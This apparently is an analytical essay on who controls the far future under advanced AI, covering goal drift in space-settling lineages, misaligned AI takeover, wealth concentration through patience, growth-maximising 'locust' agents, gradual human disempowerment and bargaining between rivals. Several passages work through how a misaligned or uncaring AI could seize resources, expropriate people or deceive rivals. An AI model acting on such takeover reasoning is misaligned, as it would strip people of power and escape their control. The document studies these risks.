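The experiment followed a single harmless trait down three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their first models produced plenty of usable data. Every generation started from the same original model, which would not be true of successors with new designs. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the main weights unchanged.

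Stated values seem to be more durable. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their answers. Across 54 runs, the wording changed, but honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in the prompts, even in a run with more than 100 rewrites. However, the models' weights stayed the same, so each model may have just kept restating what its developer had trained it to value. The study also measured only what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved.

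*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI goals to be less durable than those of living things. Evolution selected organisms for surviving on their own, while people select AI systems for being useful. The systems therefore acquire preferences from their designers and users, and lack the bodily mechanisms that make an animal's values persist. That may be true of today's systems, but an AI built to protect a particular goal could preserve it with backups and supervision instead.

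### Branches that can't confer

A lineage spread across many stars couldn't refer every hard case to one stored mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that each expedition could carry its own copy of the values and rules agreed in advance for resolving differences when branches met. If every probe flew directly from the Sun, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, each settlement would be only one step from the original, but changes could build up if settlements founded other settlements. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a change at each step, a branch 1,000 steps away would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of having different goals.

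Selection could make such changes spread. Suppose the original goals require each settlement to spend half its output on monuments. A branch that lost this goal could put all its output into new probes and claim a growing share of the stars nobody had reached. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Hanson has described a future of this kind, in which variation and selection continue as colonies spread. The process would slow down as unclaimed stars ran out. After that, if defence were easier than attack, a changed branch couldn't conquer its neighbours, and they couldn't force it to restore the original goals.

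### What has to last for a catastrophe?

If a misaligned AI wins, people lose the future as long as its descendants keep the resources, even if those descendants abandon its goals or split into factions with different aims. Goal drift would help people only if it happened to produce an AI that cared about them. MacAskill points out that calling this a long-term catastrophe also requires judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and he suspects most readers would agree that it would be.

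Descent matters less if the winner is a small group of people. Their heirs might share power, as the descendants of many absolute monarchs eventually did. For the harm to be permanent, the group's control usually has to last, and its successors have to keep using it badly. But kinder heirs couldn't bring back people the founders had killed, and they might be unable to reverse a division of space that had already given distant settlers secure territory.

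Lasting control by a broad coalition wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself and might prevent one, but the coalition could make its goals permanent too early. MacAskill worries that people who can design their descendants will give them the moral views of the time, even though moral progress may depend on new generations that think differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could make a few things permanent, such as basic human rights, and leave the rest open to voting and moral reflection. Its founders would then have to accept that their successors might vote against them.

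## What happens to the resources if no one wins?

The future's resources could also have many owners, none able to control the others. Suppose several AI developers stay within a few months of each other, the major states keep weapons that deter attack, and AI systems of many kinds own property and trade. Each lineage's share then depends on how much it saves, how fast it expands and what its rivals will agree to. Even without fighting, the shares may not stay balanced.

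### Patience and wealth

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) ends with a model in which families live for ever and differ in how patient they are. Ramsey measured patience by a discount rate, which is how much less a family values enjoyment for each year it has to wait. At about 0.7 per cent a year, enjoyment a century from now counts half as much as enjoyment today.

A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by saving, so it gets richer. One whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends more than its income and eventually borrows as much as lenders allow. Ramsey concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". (Bliss was his name for the point at which more income brings no more satisfaction.)

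The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this conjecture that leaves out bliss in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). As households accumulate capital, the interest rate falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. Saving is then no longer worthwhile for anyone else. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

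Suppose two families each spend a fraction of their wealth every year equal to their discount rate, as a common assumption about people's preferences implies. Family A has a discount rate of 1 per cent and family B 2 per cent, and both earn 5 per cent interest. Ignoring wages, A's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and B's by 3 per cent. If B starts with 99 per cent of their combined wealth, A has half of it after about 460 years and 99 per cent after about 920.

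So peaceful saving can concentrate wealth without favouring whoever was ahead at the start. An early lead only delays the point at which someone whose wealth grows faster overtakes the leader.

But the delay can be very long, and faster growth doesn't shorten it. At 50 per cent interest both families get rich much sooner, but their growth rates still differ by one percentage point, so A still needs 460 years to catch up. If AI let people claim all reachable resources within 50 years, A's share would rise from 1 per cent to only about 1.6 per cent by then. After that, A could gain only by buying from owners who were willing to sell.

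Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that early wealth matters more in an automated economy. They expect that once AI and robots can replace all labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to people who were among the richest at that point, or to their heirs. Within that group, the most patient will end up with the most. Without wages, someone with no capital couldn't start saving, and a family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back.

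The rich may also get better returns, since many of the fastest-growing companies are private and open only to large investors. In the example, one extra percentage point of interest would cancel A's advantage in patience. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that everyone would instead have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return. Each person's share of wealth would then stay roughly what it was when AI took over, if everyone also saved at the same rate.

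A patient saver can still fall behind by taking the wrong risks. Suppose an investment has equal odds each year of tripling the stake or losing all of it. Someone who invests a quarter of their wealth every year can expect it to grow by about 6 per cent a year in the long run. Someone who invests half can expect no long-run growth, and someone who invests everything soon goes bankrupt. Trammell and Patel expect the future's resources to belong to investors who stay close to the best of these strategies, which economists call the Kelly rule. An early leader could therefore lose its position by taking too little risk or too much.

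In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects that capital can grow until it dwarfs wages only if its return always stays high enough to cover wear and tear and reward saving. If the return fell too far, workers would keep a share of income. That would make the outcome less extreme, but it wouldn't spread ownership, because in Becker's model the most patient household ends up with all the capital even though returns fall.

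Other conditions can spread ownership of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a steady arrival of new households that start with nothing. In their model, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can lead less patient households to own some capital permanently.

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but it would have to be global, because faster growth makes capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, the first raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the second. The second country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at 5 per cent interest, or within a year at 100 per cent.

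### Does competition select for growth and nothing else?

Ramsey's thrifty families save because they want to enjoy their wealth later, but a lineage that never wanted to enjoy anything could save even more. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition would favour such lineages. Minds that spent time on friendship, art or play would lose to minds that only worked. Even consciousness might disappear if unconscious software could do the same jobs with fewer resources. He thought only a singleton could reliably prevent this, so having no winner might itself lead to a catastrophe.

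*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) works out how this kind of selection would affect the settlement of space. Colonists reach a star, build up their industry and launch "seeds" towards other stars, and whoever reaches a star first owns it. Suppose each frontier colony founds two more on average. Some colonies could launch earlier or aim further, lose more of their seeds, and still leave enough descendants to pull ahead and form the new frontier. The process stops only when colonies have given up all their spare growth for speed, so that each frontier colony founds just one successor on average.

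The colonists would also devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey without extra protection, halving the danger per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. Hanson expected the settlers to rush on and leave large amounts of resources unused.

Hanson's result depends on the lack of enforceable property rights at the frontier. In a mailing-list discussion earlier that year, he explained that settlers who slipped ahead of an agreed pace would be very hard to punish, because the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

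The result also depends on short hops between stars, which allow many generations of selection. *Space races* contrasts this with settlement by long hops, which takes few generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan of direct flights, for example, would create no chain of colonies to evolve. The original senders might still race each other, but their probes wouldn't become more reckless along the way.

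The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*. The first is a wasteful race in which everyone would prefer to slow down, so an enforceable agreement could help everyone. The second, harder problem is "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption of resources for their own sake. They have no reason to agree to slow down, because they have no other use for the resources they would save.

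Locusts would have a large advantage over anyone who spent a steady fraction of their wealth on other things. If wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and a community spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on living well, a locust that starts with the same wealth will be about 150 times as rich after 500 years.

### Waiting until the race is over

A patient community could keep up by living like the locusts until there was nothing left to claim, and only then using its resources for what it cared about. Carlsmith discusses this reply as the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's term for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals.

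In space, copying the locusts might require very little sacrifice. A probe able to build a civilisation would already carry an enormous amount of information, and instructions about what to do after the race would add hardly any more. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of ten billion years. Even that delay would eventually matter if the race could go on forever, but it will end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

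Some values require spending now, because people alive today need food and protection. How expensive this is depends on whether the spending grows. Suppose a community spends a fixed amount every year, equal to 1 per cent of its starting wealth. If wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, the community ends up with 80 per cent as much as a locust that started with the same wealth. At 100 per cent growth, it ends up with 99 per cent as much. Faster growth reduces the share of wealth lost by looking after a fixed number of people, as long as their demands don't grow too.

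Waiting also fails if speed requires destroying what everyone is racing for. Carlsmith imagines locusts burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A community that did the same would have nothing left to enjoy in the galaxy it burned, and one that refused could lose the next galaxy to a faster rival. The speed of light limits this danger, since probes already travelling close to it would gain little speed by burning more.

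Carlsmith lists other ways copying could fail. A ruthless agent might win by lying or exploiting others, which a good agent would refuse to do. The ruthless agent might also have no fragile humans to protect, or save time on testing because it didn't care whether its successors kept its goals.

He concludes that the best futures probably require people to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. This frightens him too, because it might take a great deal of surveillance and central control, which could be abused. He also doubts that a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and it's possible that any mind that intelligent is conscious.

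### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of the future even if no AI was a locust and nobody seized power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles, competition would push institutions to rely on people less, and people would have less power to correct those institutions.

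These losses could reinforce each other, even if each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, as is already true of some oil-rich governments. The companies could then get laws that suited them, and AI-written media could make the change seem normal.

One reply is that people can have influence without working. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work but serves the parents' purposes. Similarly, people who owned AI systems that reliably followed their wishes could have those systems earn money, negotiate and warn them about threats to their position.

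Trammell and Patel reply to the related claim that democracy will collapse once workers lose their economic importance. They point out that redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. They also think people can have power because of the damage they could cause, not only because they are needed for production. A society might deliberately keep that power widely shared, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit.

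These replies assume that people begin with property, votes or some other power, and that the institutions protecting it survive. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that those institutions would weaken. People would have the best chance of strengthening them before AI replaced most workers, while a strike or a tax revolt could still hurt employers or governments.

### The case for keeping power divided

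Hanson is more optimistic about living among powerful AIs. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that living under the same laws as future robots matters more than sharing values with them. AIs that traded with each other would need property rights and contracts. Robbing humans would weaken the rules that protected the AIs' own property, so they might leave us alone, much as young workers don't rob retired people who own a lot and produce little.

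This fails if the AIs can protect each other's property while ignoring ours. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves and still took most of the continent from the people who lived there.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make conquest difficult. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is much harder to hack. He gives Switzerland as an example of favourable terrain helping a free society survive. If many groups could defend themselves easily, an early leader would find it harder to control them, and there would be less need for a world government. The same defences could protect a local tyrant, though, and they wouldn't stop one economy from outgrowing the others.

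Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether competition could protect people from AIs that don't care about them and that no government can punish. Each AI controls one area, and people can move some of their production to a rival's area. An AI can take everything people have, or "skim" a smaller amount that leaves them willing to stay. Skimming pays if

δ·(S − s) ≥ S − T

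Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything once, s is what it gets each year after people have fled, and T is what it gets each year by skimming. The discount factor δ is how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI skims if δ is at least two-thirds. An AI that expects to exist for a very long time would probably be more patient than that. Thompson therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything.

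The model gives less support to divided power than it seems to. Thompson gets the same inequality for a single AI with no rivals, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. In both cases people are safe because the AI profits from their work. If it could replace them with machines and earn 50 a year from the same land, s would be greater than T, and the AI would not skim, however patient it was. Thompson replies that even a superintelligence might leave simple work to people so it could concentrate on harder problems. But it might be able to build cheap machines for the simple work, and they might need less land and energy than people do.

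### Dividing the resources without a fight

Rivals who don't care about each other could still agree to divide the resources, because a fight would waste some of them. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the total by fighting. Fighting is then worth 60 per cent to A and 20 per cent to B. Both sides do better with any division that gives A between 60 and 80 per cent.

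Agreement is easier if the parties value each additional galaxy less than the one before. Suppose that quadrupling a government's resources only doubles their value to it. A would then accept 49 per cent of the resources for certain instead of a 70 per cent chance of everything, and B would accept 9 per cent instead of a 30 per cent chance. They could settle even if fighting wasted no resources. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value the last galaxy as much as the first, so it would settle only to avoid that waste.

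Fearon also explained why such bargains fail. Each side has reason to exaggerate its strength. In AI, the best evidence of a developer's strength may be an unreleased model that it can't reveal without helping its rivals. The two sides may then disagree so much about who would win that no division satisfies both.

A more basic difficulty is that the balance of power can change after the agreement. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, and each would expect a fight to be worth 40 per cent of the resources after losses. Next year A will have a 90 per cent chance of winning, and fighting will be worth nothing to B. A could then demand almost everything. Both would prefer a permanent equal split to a fight today, but B can't rely on A to honour one. Unless A can bind itself or hand over enough now, B does better to attack immediately. Rapid AI progress worsens this problem because the odds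 could change more in a year than they used to in decades.

AI might also help to solve this problem. The rivals could build a system together, inspect it, and give it control of the machines that settle space, with instructions to enforce the division. Trammell and Patel see a tenuous hope that AI will make it easier to monitor agreements and to commit to punishing anyone who breaks them. The rivals would first have to be sure that the system had no hidden loyalty to one of them. They would also have to put the terms into the probes before launch, because any that broke the agreement later would be so hard to catch.

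An early lead would still matter in such a bargain, because the shares would reflect how strong each party was when it agreed. But a small lead would usually bring only a slightly larger share. A weak party could still do well in absolute terms, since even 1 per cent of the Sun's output is far more power than people use today. People who couldn't resist the others or set them back in any way would have no bargaining power, and would get only what the owners chose to give them.
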